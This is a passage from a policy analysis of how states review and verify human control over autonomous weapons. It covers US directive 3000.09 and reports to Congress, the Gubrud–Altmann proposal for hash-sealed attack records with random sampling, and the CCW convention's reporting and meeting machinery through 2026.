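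The exemptions also depend on what the military intends. A munition that can pick its own targets does not need the senior review if the military intends to use it only against targets an operator has selected. Under the GGE chair's reading of the September 2026 text, the test is instead what a weapon can do. The directive partly closes this gap by forbidding commanders to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval.

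The loitering munition in the example would need the senior review, because "armoured vehicles" is a class of targets and not a particular group that an operator has chosen. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The approved version is the right baseline, but the directive gives no figure for "substantially" and does not list flight time. Officials would compare the features one at a time, so they could find that none differs substantially even though the risk has grown sixfold.

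The armed service that owns the munition also has to decide whether to submit it again. A working group of officials and lawyers can advise on whether a weapon needs the senior review, but only when the service asks. Testing is a better safeguard, since the directive requires further tests after any change to a weapon in service. The new software and the new battery would therefore require new tests, but the wider area would lead to them only if the service's own monitoring detected it.

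The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver clause does not cover the separately required legal review, so a weapon exempted from the senior review should still undergo a legal one.

### Reports to Congress

Congress has some view of this process through three recent defence authorisation laws, the annual acts that set military policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The law for fiscal year 2025 added a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the first was due by 31 December 2025, but it is unclear whether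 the Pentagon delivered it on time.

Each report after the first covers the period since the last one, according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, a summary of the law in the policy database AGORA. A committee can therefore follow approvals from year to year, which makes this one of the few arrangements that resemble regular monitoring from outside the armed forces. But the law concerns approval and deployment, so a report could apparently list every approved weapon without any information on how quickly operators make decisions or how often they abort attacks.

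Under the 2026 law, as given in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the Pentagon must notify the committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, so the committees will probably learn much more than the public or foreign governments. The law also adds legal reviews to the yearly reports.

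This information would be useful partly because so little has been made public. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, the Pentagon said that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review, according to a statement quoted by Breaking Defense. The outlet noted that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver, and outsiders could not tell which. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss how the process applied to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

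### What is in force in late 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update, so the 2023 version may no longer apply in December 2026.

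The duties to Congress are more certain because they are in statutes, and the waiver rule explicitly covers "any successor directive". But the waiver rule would have little effect if the new version of the directive dropped the senior review or exempted more weapons from it. The Pentagon would then need fewer waivers and send fewer notices, which outsiders could mistake for greater compliance.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy now has a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The yearly review covers the rules, not individual weapons. It could tighten the rules when accidents or tests reveal a problem. It could equally loosen them, and the memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy".

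Some of its other provisions would help with monitoring. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. It also directs agencies to use contracts or other means to prevent companies from materially modifying an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The government seems mainly concerned that suppliers might restrict or disable their products, but the same contracts could give reviewers a reliable list of software changes, which they need to decide when to review a weapon again.

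The speed of the revision worried Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any change that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, and that an enemy might deliberately trigger such incidents in hastily fielded weapons.

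Congress has also considered making the review process harder to change. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the 2027 defence authorisation law that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June. The draft would write the existing review into law, require weapons to record target selection data and logic, and create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses like those involving the Patriot system in 1991.

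The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Democratic senators Coons and Reed (2026), but the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The bill also aims to maximise the military's use of autonomy, which probably helped win the majority's support. The draft is not law, and it is unclear whether these provisions have survived. They would also depend on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

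The reviewers' workload is likely to grow. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command to build and field large numbers of inexpensive drones, and that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial operations. Frequent updates to many types of drone would require reviewers to decide whether systems "substantially differ" far more often than a few large missile programmes did.

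The American case supports only part of Article 36's argument. American policy requires officials to ask whether a weapon allows human judgement, though no treaty does, so a government can add this question to its reviews without a new international duty. But a single presidential memorandum reopened the whole policy, with a three-month deadline. A treaty duty would be harder to remove, at least for states that joined.

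### Making reviews comparable

Efforts to align national reviews have focused on procedure. A 2006 ICRC guide covers the legal questions to ask, the experts to involve and the records to keep. The GGE's 2019 guiding principles restate the duty to review new weapons. Government lawyers discuss their methods at expert meetings. Britain and the United States publish descriptions of their procedures but not their reviews.

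These efforts help a state that is setting up its first review, because it can copy a working procedure. They do much less to make results consistent across states. Article 36 found that even close allies used the basic terms differently in 2017. The Netherlands rejected "fully autonomous weapons", by which it meant weapons without meaningful human control. Germany and France used the same term but suggested that such weapons could still be under sufficient human control. Lawyers in the three countries could follow the same guide and still classify the same munition differently.

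States could compare their conclusions without revealing secrets by reviewing an invented weapon. Each would receive the same file on a fictional loitering munition, with its target profile, test results and three planned updates, one of them new software. Each would then report which conditions it would impose and which updates would require a new review. If one state required a new review for the software and another accepted all three updates without one, their standards would differ. Such results would give the GGE better material than general descriptions of procedure, though they would not prove that either state applies the same care to its own weapons.

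Reviewers also disagree about what counts as part of a weapon. The American directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so a decision aid that only suggests targets probably falls outside it. CSIS argues for treating the software-driven "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Article 36's example of the drone and the separate computer supports much the same conclusion. Under this approach, a review could cover tools like Lavender or Maven.

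### Secrecy, self-judgement and access

The main objection to relying on national reviews is that a ministry judges in secret a weapon it wants to use. Reviewers may be conscientious, but they work under the people who set the deadlines. This conflict of interest does the most damage before a review begins, when an official decides that an update is too small to need one. People outside the ministry may never learn that the question came up, and there is no file to examine later.

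Reviews also take place before a weapon is used. A reviewer can confirm that an operator has a stop command and knows how to use it, but needs evidence from actual attacks to find out what operators do in practice.

Supporters of national reviews can reply that these reviews already exist and that reviewers can see the target profile, the software and the classified test results, which foreign inspectors are unlikely to see. Reviewers can also stop a weapon before it harms anyone, or impose limits on it. Russia, China and Türkiye resisted outside scrutiny in the GGE, and a stronger duty to review would be much easier for them to accept than inspections.

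The reply is a convincing reason to keep and improve the reviews, but it does not make them a form of verification, because the evidence stays with the state whose claims need checking. The reviewers' access to classified data reassures other governments only if those governments learn some result of the review.

A yearly summary could provide that while revealing little about a weapon's weaknesses, such as how to deceive it. Each state would publish how many autonomous weapons it had reviewed, how many it had rejected or approved with conditions, and how many modifications it had made with and without a new review. If a state reported 40 software updates and no new reviews, other governments could ask why, but they would still have to trust its figures.

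## Tamper-evident attack records: the Gubrud and Altmann proposal

Other governments would learn little more from touring a state's depots than from the published totals of its weapons reviews, because a munition that waits for an operator to approve each target and one that attacks on its own may differ only in software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, therefore proposed checking attacks instead of weapons. The attacking state would keep a sealed record of every attack, and an international organisation could later request the record and check whether anyone had altered it.

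Mark Gubrud was then at Princeton University, and Jürgen Altmann is a German physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985. They wrote the proposal for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that campaigns against autonomous weapons and has no connection with the Red Cross. The treaty they proposed would ban weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision, except for some last-second defences against missiles and shells.

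### Weapons that look the same

A remotely operated weapon may already find, track and rank targets, and need its operator only for a final "go" signal. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that removing this step could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which require conspicuous equipment such as rows of centrifuges. Building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have built paintball guns that pick their own targets.

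In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors used a neutron detector. No instrument can distinguish munitions by their software in this way, because a munition gives off the same heat and radio signals whether or not its program waits for a human. Fujimoto and Benz also think the methods for working out what a neural network has learned are too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept.

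Software also moves easily from one weapon to another. In February 2026 the US Air Force validated a common software architecture for autonomy on several types of uncrewed combat aircraft, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II*. If several aircraft share software, one update could change how all of them behave, and an inspector who identified an aircraft's type would still know little about who decides on its attacks.

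Inspecting the software would not solve the problem either. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, notes that even well-documented programs are hard to interpret, and that a state could deliberately obscure its own. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that armed forces would find such inspections far too intrusive, and that a state could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. He would have preferred a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors can see bomb bays and missile mounting points, but he accepts that the about 40 countries that already own armed drones will not give them up.

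Because no state can prove that its weapons lack a hidden autonomous mode, Gubrud proposes that states instead show that a person made the decision in a particular attack. A state can produce evidence of this if it recorded the attack properly at the time.

### From the order to the archive

Suppose an operator at a control station uses an armed drone to fire a missile at an armoured vehicle. Under the 2013 scheme, the following would happen:

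1. The station records the video and other data on the operator's screen, a second video of the operator's hands and console, and the commands the console receives. It also records codes for the operator and the commander who answer for the attack. The codes could be in physical keys that these two people have to guard, and the weapon would not work without the keys.
2. When the operator orders the attack, the station sets aside the part of the recording from just before the selection of the target up to the order. The state keeps this file as the primary record of the attack.
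3. The station calculates a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint of the file. A "glass box" stores the hash together with the time of the order. Its name is a play on the black box of an aircraft, since anybody may know how its hardware and software work.
4. A second glass box, on the drone, detects the launch of the missile. It stores the time of the launch and a hash of the drone's own data. The first box sends its hash and time to the second over the radio link.
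5. Inspectors from the treaty organisation visit at intervals, check that both boxes are working and properly installed, and copy the hashes and times into an archive.

The records in the two boxes can be checked against each other. If the station's box records an order at 14:03:10 and the drone's box records a launch at 14:03:08, the order cannot have caused the launch. If the drone's box never received the station's hash, the station and the drone may have been out of contact when the missile was fired, and the state would have to explain who decided on the attack. The boxes' clocks would need to agree to within a fraction of a second, because an order and a launch can be that close together.

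Suppose a neighbouring state then alleges that the drone attacked without a human decision. The treaty organisation asks the attacking state for the record, calculates the file's hash and compares it with the hash archived for that time. If the hashes differ, somebody has altered the file or sent the wrong one. If they match, the examiners can watch what the operator saw and did, and extract the decision time and other indicators of weak control from the record.

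In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann wanted the organisation to ask for records only when it had good grounds for suspicion. A year later Gubrud considered adding a quota of random checks, and Altmann's 2024 version allows both. Grounds for suspicion would include a reaction too fast for a human, or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a plausible number of operators could control. Altmann would have the organisation wait some months before requesting a record, though probably not much more than a year, so that the record no longer affects the fighting.

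The examiners would also need a standard for judging what they see. Gubrud and Altmann criticise the 2012 American directive for relying on an operator to "select" targets without making clear what that involves. The operator might move a cursor onto a vehicle, or just say "Go" when the computer presents a single group of targets. They suggest requiring one unmistakable action to choose the target whenever there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. They also want commanders to judge targets without any machine preprocessing of raw data. Taken literally, that would rule out most modern cameras, so a treaty would need a more practical rule.

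The mismatch is larger with the GGE's 2026 elements, because they allow indirect control. When a munition searches a road for troop carriers, no operator picks each target, so there would be no such decision to record. States could adapt the scheme by sealing the mission order, target profile, and area and time limits at launch, and later the munition's log of positions and strikes. The examiners could then establish whether the munition had stayed within its limits, but not whether those limits were strict enough.

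### What a matching hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning with 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes the code to one beginning with 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same code, so anyone who has the file can reproduce its code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown video from its code, or to make a second file with the same code.

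If the hashes match, the organisation knows that the file is the one the station hashed at the time of the attack, but not that its contents are true. Similarly, a signature across the flap of an envelope can show that nobody has opened it since it was signed, but not that the letter inside is accurate.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) describe the destruction of an elementary school in Minab, Iran, by a Tomahawk missile on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Citing a Military Times investigation, Wan and colleagues give the likely cause as old data in the Maven system, which still classified the site as a military compound although it had been a school for over a decade. If the targeting staff had sealed a record of their decision, it would have passed every test for tampering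 even if the data behind it was out of date. Investigators could still have used the record to see what was on the screens and whether anyone questioned it.

Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave an order, and aim only for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge. They include the second video, of the operator's hands, for this purpose. It could be staged, but that would be much harder than faking a log entry with the operator's name.

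Gubrud and Altmann also want a state to be able to reveal only some verified details of an attack. This requires more than one hash, because the organisation needs the entire file to check a hash. If the state blurs part of the video to hide a secret sensor, the video no longer matches its hash. The state could instead hash the video, the commands and the map separately and hand over only the parts the inquiry needs. The station would have to add a long secret random number to very short parts before hashing them. Otherwise, if a part contained only the word "approved" or "rejected", anyone could hash both words and see which result matched.

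*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) addresses a similar problem for nuclear weapons. It proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would let one state track another's warheads while the details stay secret. The design combines American and Russian hash functions, so neither country has to rely entirely on the other's. The same combination would suit attack records, because mathematicians might find a weakness in one function during the decades a treaty is in force.

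### How many records to examine

Examining every attack would be slow and would reveal a great deal about how an armed force fights, so a treaty organisation would probably take a random sample. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 attacks in a year, 20 of them without real human control, and examiners can always tell from the record when control was missing. The organisation draws 100 records. The chance that the first is from an attack with real human control is 980 in 1,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 979 in 999, and so on. Multiplying all 100 fractions gives a chance of about 12% that the sample includes none of the 20, so the organisation has about an 88% chance of finding at least one.

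| Attacks without real control, out of 1,000 | Chance of finding at least one in 20 records | In 50 records | In 100 records | In 200 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% | 89% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% | 41% | 67% |

Finding rare failures requires a large sample. If five of the 1,000 recorded attacks were bad, the organisation would have to examine about 450 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it instead examined 100 records each year, and five of each year's 1,000 attacks were bad, the chance of finding at least one would rise from 41% in the first year to almost 80% over three years.

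Missing records are a bigger problem than small samples. If the force never recorded 10 of its 20 bad attacks, the chance with 100 draws falls from 88% to about 66%. If it recorded none of them, the chance is zero, even if the organisation examines every record it has. If all 20 were recorded but examiners recognise a bad attack only half the time, the chance is about 64%.

The organisation would have to draw the sample itself, from its own archive of hashes, after the attacks. If the state chose the records, or knew the selection in advance, these percentages would be invalid.

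A sample of 100 is better at deterring violations than at measuring them. If 20 of 1,000 attacks were violations, the organisation would find two on average. But finding two would be consistent with a true number anywhere from three to more than 60, so it would be a poor basis for concluding that control had weakened since last year. Any particular attack, even one that killed 50 civilians, would have only a one in ten chance of being in the sample, so the organisation would also need the right to ask for specific records.

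### Checking the software after all

Hashes could also allow limited software inspections. CSET's *AI Verification*, an older study from a research centre at Georgetown University, discusses hashing a weapon's software so that inspectors can spot later changes. The inspectors would compare this year's hash with last year's, without seeing the program. They would learn only whether the software had changed, and with frequent updates it nearly always will have. The method would be more useful if each attack record included the hash of the software in use. An examiner could then ask whether the state had held a weapons review for that version.

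*Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, by Li, Zhu and Lyu, proposes shifting the focus of arms control from hardware to a neural network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and its training history. This would help establish which recognition software a weapon uses. It would not show who decides on an attack, because a network that recognises tanks can have the same weights in a weapon that waits for approval and in one that does not.

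Most recent research on verifying AI agreements deals with something much larger than a munition. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, considers rules for AI projects that use thousands of specialised chips for months. It describes six ways to check such projects. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as how much power the chips use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies.

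The technical methods transfer poorly to weapons. Inspectors can attach a device to a data centre and return to it, but a loitering munition has only a small computer and may exist for only 20 minutes after launch. One chip feature, secure boot, might be useful because it lets a computer start only software with an approved digital signature. But Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

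The methods that rely on people look more promising for weapons. A secret autonomous mode needs programmers, testers and crews, any of whom could report it. Gubrud and Altmann expected that a powerful one would also need extensive trials, which are hard to hide. As Baker and colleagues say of whistleblowers generally, the likelihood of a report depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A soldier who reports a secret weapon in wartime also risks far more than a whistleblower at an AI company.

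Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful because physical inspections of data centres can often replace technical tools that do not exist yet. Weapons are closer to the opposite case, because hashes and secure clocks already exist, while access to a control station near the front is much harder to get.

Verification has had surprisingly little attention in the debate on autonomous weapons, as Altmann remarked in 2024. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), an expert group, examined it for a possible CCW protocol. iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019) is a four-page overview of challenges and possible solutions for policymakers, and it expressly does not set out a verification regime. Like the NGO Article 36, iPRAW told the GGE that national weapons reviews alone were not sufficient.

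### Secrets in the archive

Armed forces will worry about what the records reveal. Gubrud and Altmann reply that the state keeps the recordings and that anyone who broke into the archive would find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes but not of the times stored with them. A list of times for each control station would reveal how often attacks were made from it, at what hours, and when they stopped. The organisation would also hold a register of every remotely operated weapon, which would be very useful to an enemy.

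Inspectors can reduce this risk by collecting the hashes only every few months, so that a thief gets an old list. But a long delay gives a state more time to tamper with its glass boxes before the hashes reach the archive. Altmann suggests that states could collect the hashes on a national server, from which the organisation would download them more often over a secure channel. This would shorten the time for tampering, but the archive would contain more recent information about the fighting. Negotiators would have to choose an interval, perhaps a short one in peacetime and a longer one in war.

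The recordings are more sensitive than the archive. Even a year after an attack, a video can reveal how well a sensor works at night or how low a drone must fly, and the same drone may still be in service. Hashing each part of the record separately would help, as would letting examiners watch the video on the state's own premises.

### Staged, withheld and missing records

A state that breaks the rules has an obvious reason to withhold the record, so the treaty could make refusal to hand it over a procedural violation. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can do this, and that inspectors can presume a serious violation from a refusal to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The archive makes such a rule workable because the organisation can tell from the hash that a record once existed.

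Even honest forces will lose some records, for example when a missile hits a control station or a disk fails. A treaty could require states to report losses promptly, and the treaty organisation could compare loss rates between units and years. If a force lost 1% of its records in most months but 15% in the month of a disputed offensive, the organisation would have reason to ask for witnesses and other evidence.

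Staging a record is harder because the screen data, the video of the operator, the commands and the weapon's own data would all have to agree and reach the glass boxes at the time of the attack. A state could not invent a convincing human decision months later, after a complaint. It could still have a person at the console approve whatever the computer proposes, which would produce an authentic record of only nominal control.

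The biggest gap is probably attacks by weapons outside the system. Only registered weapons would have glass boxes, so a state could keep a perfect archive and still have a second, undeclared arsenal. Outsiders could look for attacks that are missing from the archive, and Altmann also proposes collecting information from witnesses and the internet. He acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically.

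### Cheap drones that do not come back

The scheme dates from a time when armed drones were mostly large, expensive aircraft that returned to base. Ukraine and Russia have since built and fielded more than a million drones each, according to Kallenborn. Altmann calls the extra cost of recording negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. This is plausible for a large aircraft, but even a modest tamper-resistant box would add noticeably to the price of a small attack drone that costs a few hundred dollars, and an army at war would rather spend the money on more drones.

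Random sampling works almost as well for a million attacks as for 1,000. If 2% of a million attacks lacked real control, a random sample of 100 records would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. The difficulty is equipping hundreds of thousands of drones and their control stations to keep these records.

Installing glass boxes only at the control stations would reduce the number needed, since each station may launch thousands of drones. Altmann suggests something similar for weapons that destroy themselves in the attack. The weapon would send its data to the station just before impact, and the station would calculate both hashes. This avoids losing the box with the weapon, but it gives up the weapon's independent evidence, because both hashes come from equipment in the same place. Altmann says rules for these weapons still need work.

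The method also depends on a working radio link, but the ability to operate without one is among the main attractions of autonomous weapons, as Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains. Jamming would therefore leave gaps in the records of the attacks in which nobody could have intervened. A treaty could restrict what a weapon may do after losing contact. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June and that is not law, would forbid an uncrewed weapon that loses contact to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The last sealed record before the loss of contact could then show whether the operator had selected the target.

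Kallenborn sees the heavy losses as an opportunity, because investigators can examine drones that crash or are shot down, and may find flight logs, images and video. A drone with no means of receiving commands was very likely autonomous, while one without a specialised AI chip very likely was not. This method will often fail, because military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. It is also politically weak, because the enemy usually holds the wreck and has an interest in the result. Attack records would complement it well, because neither side could easily dismiss a wreck's flight log that agreed with the attacking state's sealed record.

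### Access during a war

Gubrud and Altmann assume that inspectors will visit control stations regularly to check the glass boxes. In a war, many stations will be close to the fighting or will move every day, and no government will want foreigners to know where the stations are. The boxes would have to work for months without a visit, and inspectors would then need to determine whether anyone had tampered with them. Altmann rules out monitoring battles as they happen, because it would be too intrusive and could give an enemy useful information.

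His delay of about a year also suits short wars best. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, and a record from the war's second year could still have been sensitive in its third. A treaty could let states postpone a request while the fighting continued, but then human control might weaken for years before anyone outside noticed. A compromise would be to keep lodging hashes throughout the war, so that the records stay sealed, and to examine a small sample of the records from units that have changed their equipment or left the front.

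Altmann considers political will the main problem, and the history of arms control supports him. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% have no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. This record makes a new inspectorate for autonomous weapons unlikely in the near future, even if the glass boxes work well.

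Governments have reasons to keep the records, though. Armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks, according to Altmann. Schiff's bill and the Senate committee's draft defence law would both require records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions, detailed enough for a later review of each engagement. Only cleared American personnel would see these records, but a force that already keeps them would need little extra work to add a hash. Altmann suggests that states could start voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary that holds the hashes and confirms on request that a recording is authentic.

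He also thinks engineers could test the glass boxes in simulations before any state commits itself. A trial on a firing range with dummy warheads would be a useful next step. A computer would make the decision in some of the attacks, and examiners who did not know which would try to identify them from the sealed records. The sampling figures assume that an examiner always succeeds, and the trial would replace that assumption with a measured success rate.

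## The convention's own review machinery

An archive of attack records would need an organisation to keep it, and governments would have to meet regularly to discuss what the records showed. The CCW already has meetings, yearly reports and a small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit. If the GGE's instrument became a sixth protocol, it would automatically inherit the review conferences, the annual meetings of the parties, a compliance mechanism dating from 2006 and the unit's services. It would not inherit the yearly conferences and reports on landmines and explosive remnants of war, because clauses in the two protocols on those subjects establish them.

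### What a sixth protocol would inherit

At the five-yearly review conferences, which began in 1995, the parties are supposed to go through the convention and its protocols article by article, but the review can be cursory. The United Nations' *Draft Final Document of the Third Review Conference* (2006) reviews the protocol on incendiary weapons in one sentence, in which the conference "takes note of the provisions of this Protocol". A note beside it shows that the drafters took the sentence from the two previous conferences. The protocol on blinding lasers gets the same sentence. The landmine protocol, which has its own meetings and reports, gets five paragraphs, including a call for states to report on time. If a protocol on autonomous weapons had no meetings of its own, its review would probably also be a single sentence.

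Software can also change a lot in the five years between conferences. The loitering munition whose risk grew sixfold could go through all three of its changes in that time.

In the years between, the parties hold an annual meeting, normally for three days. The provisional agenda for the 2025 meeting included an item on the "status of implementation of and compliance with the Convention and its Protocols" (United Nations, 2025). Questions about human control would fit under this item.

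States took more than 25 years to agree on a compliance mechanism for the convention. They first proposed one while negotiating the convention in 1978 to 1980, and again at the first two review conferences, according to UNODA's *CCW Compliance Mechanism*. The United Nations' *Working Paper on Compliance* (2002) includes South Africa's proposal to add articles on consultation and compliance to the treaty. In 2006 the parties settled for a review conference decision that covers the convention and all its protocols, as UN Geneva's *CCW Third Review Conference adopts final declaration and agrees* (2006) announced. Under it, states consult one another about problems, report each year on compliance, and can turn to a pool of experts.

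The experts advise parties but do not inspect them. A party may consult them only about "the fulfilment of its own legal obligations", according to a United Nations text of the decision, and the Secretary-General chooses them in consultation with that party. It is unclear whether any state has requested an expert. The CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Compliance Annual Reports Analysis* (2024) covers 18 years of reporting under the mechanism and mentions no request. A government cannot send the experts to a neighbour it suspects of a violation, and it has little reason to invite them if it is violating the rules itself. The most likely user would be a state that wants to comply but lacks the expertise.

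Some parties send reports every year, but most do not. From 2007 to 2024, an average of 38% of parties reported each year. Reporting peaked in 2022, when 60 parties (48%) sent reports. By the end of August 2024, the unit had received that year's reports from 55 of the 126 parties. Forty parties had never reported, and only three had done so every year.

The reports also contain little new information. They cover military training, technical requirements, legislation and cooperation with other states. In 2024, 49 of the 55 reporting states indicated no change in their information on training and public education, and 44 reported no change in legislation. That may be satisfactory for a ban on blinding lasers, which a state either has in its law or does not, but human control can weaken without any change in the training syllabus or the law.

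The support unit collects and circulates reports and prepares documents for the meetings, but it does not check what states claim. It is also short of resources. Voluntary contributions funded its 2024 analysis, which included a count of the states that had reported.

The parties pay for the meetings, and some pay late. In 2017 unpaid contributions led to the cancellation of the GGE's planned first session. The 2024 annual meeting urged all parties to honour their financial obligations, and a year later the parties scheduled every meeting of 2026 "subject to available resources", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The size of the shortfall is unclear. If a technical group were comparing reports from year to year, a lack of funds could cancel its meetings and break the continuity it needs to notice gradual change.

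### Yearly reports on mines and explosive remnants

The amended landmine protocol of 1996 restricts mines and booby-traps without banning them altogether. Its parties hold a conference every year, and a group of experts meets for two days beforehand. Each party must send an annual report by 31 March, early enough for the experts to consider it. The United Nations' *CCW Amended Protocol II Database* holds the reports submitted since 2006.

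A larger share of parties report under the landmine protocol than under the compliance mechanism. The United Nations' *Final document* (2025) for that year's conference lists reports from 68 of 107 parties, or 64%, against 44% for the compliance reports of 2024. The difference may arise because the protocol itself requires the landmine reports, while the compliance reports rest on a decision, though over a third of the protocol's parties still sent nothing. Parties to the protocol may also have more to report, since they chose to join it and many have minefields to clear or demining projects to describe.

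Some of the reports give other governments little or no information. South Korea, Mauritius and the Maldives did not share theirs with the other parties, and Cabo Verde shared only the part on training and public education. Six states sent a summary sheet, which a state can use when little or nothing has changed. Pakistan and Spain sent their reports after the experts had met.

The protocol's technical annex is a useful precedent because it sets numerical limits on how a weapon performs. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted these figures. A protocol on autonomous weapons could set similar limits for a stop command or a self-destruct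 timer. But the landmine figures have not changed in 30 years. States report on their own compliance, and the protocol gives no outsider the right to test the mines.

Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, has a similar conference, experts' meeting and national report. The United Nations' *Draft final document* (2025) for the protocol's conference asks parties to keep encouraging "a higher rate of national reporting", as the 2021 review conference did. It also quotes the article under which a conference is held if a majority of the protocol's parties, and at least 18, agree. A single state therefore cannot stop a conference from being called, though it can still obstruct the conference once it opens.

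Article 4 of Protocol V is the closest thing in the CCW to the attack records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed. It obliges states, as far as practicable, to record their use of explosive ordnance, keep the information, and pass it after the fighting to whoever controls the area, so that clearance teams can find unexploded shells. The duty would cover the warhead of a loitering munition, but not who chose the target. The article shows that armed forces can accept a duty to keep records during a war and share them afterwards, at least when the records concern where munitions fell. The parties voluntarily discuss at their meetings how they carry out the article, subject to national rules on sensitive information.

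### The meetings of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, two months before the annual meeting, the regional groups still had no candidate to chair it. A Ugandan diplomat then agreed to be chair on the understanding that the meeting would last one day instead of three, with no general debate. The meeting took 31 minutes, according to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025). Delegates approved the dates and cost estimates for 2026 and did not discuss compliance. Governments and organisations submitted 19 papers, but nobody had to answer questions about them.

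The official report attributes the short format to the conditions of the nomination, not to lack of money. States also struggled to find a president for the 2026 review conference. The eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate one, the Non-Aligned Movement could not find a candidate, and Switzerland's ambassador was nominated only in June 2026, five months before the conference. Varella finds this difficulty unsurprising after meetings in which some states refused to confirm the rules of procedure, blocked observers or insisted on informal sessions.

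The dispute over observers had already affected the landmine conference on 11 November 2025, where the parties could not agree on the agenda or the rules of procedure and held only one plenary meeting. Observers include the ICRC, campaign groups and the European Union, which has attended since 1995. Russia objects mainly to the EU, which has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons*).

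At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia argued that the rules give observers no automatic right to speak in plenary sessions, according to the United Nations transcript. It accepted the rules for that meeting on the understanding that observers would keep to their specialities and not accuse any state. If they did not, it said, the decision to confirm the rules would be "null and void".

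In November Russia asked for further conditions on observers. They would speak only in one segment at the end of the day, and the whole segment would stop if any party complained that an observer had broken the conditions. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and other EU members objected that it would let one delegation take over the president's powers, and the United States and Britain also criticised the conditions. The conferences on explosive remnants and landmines, on 12 and 13 November, both ended without adopting an agenda.

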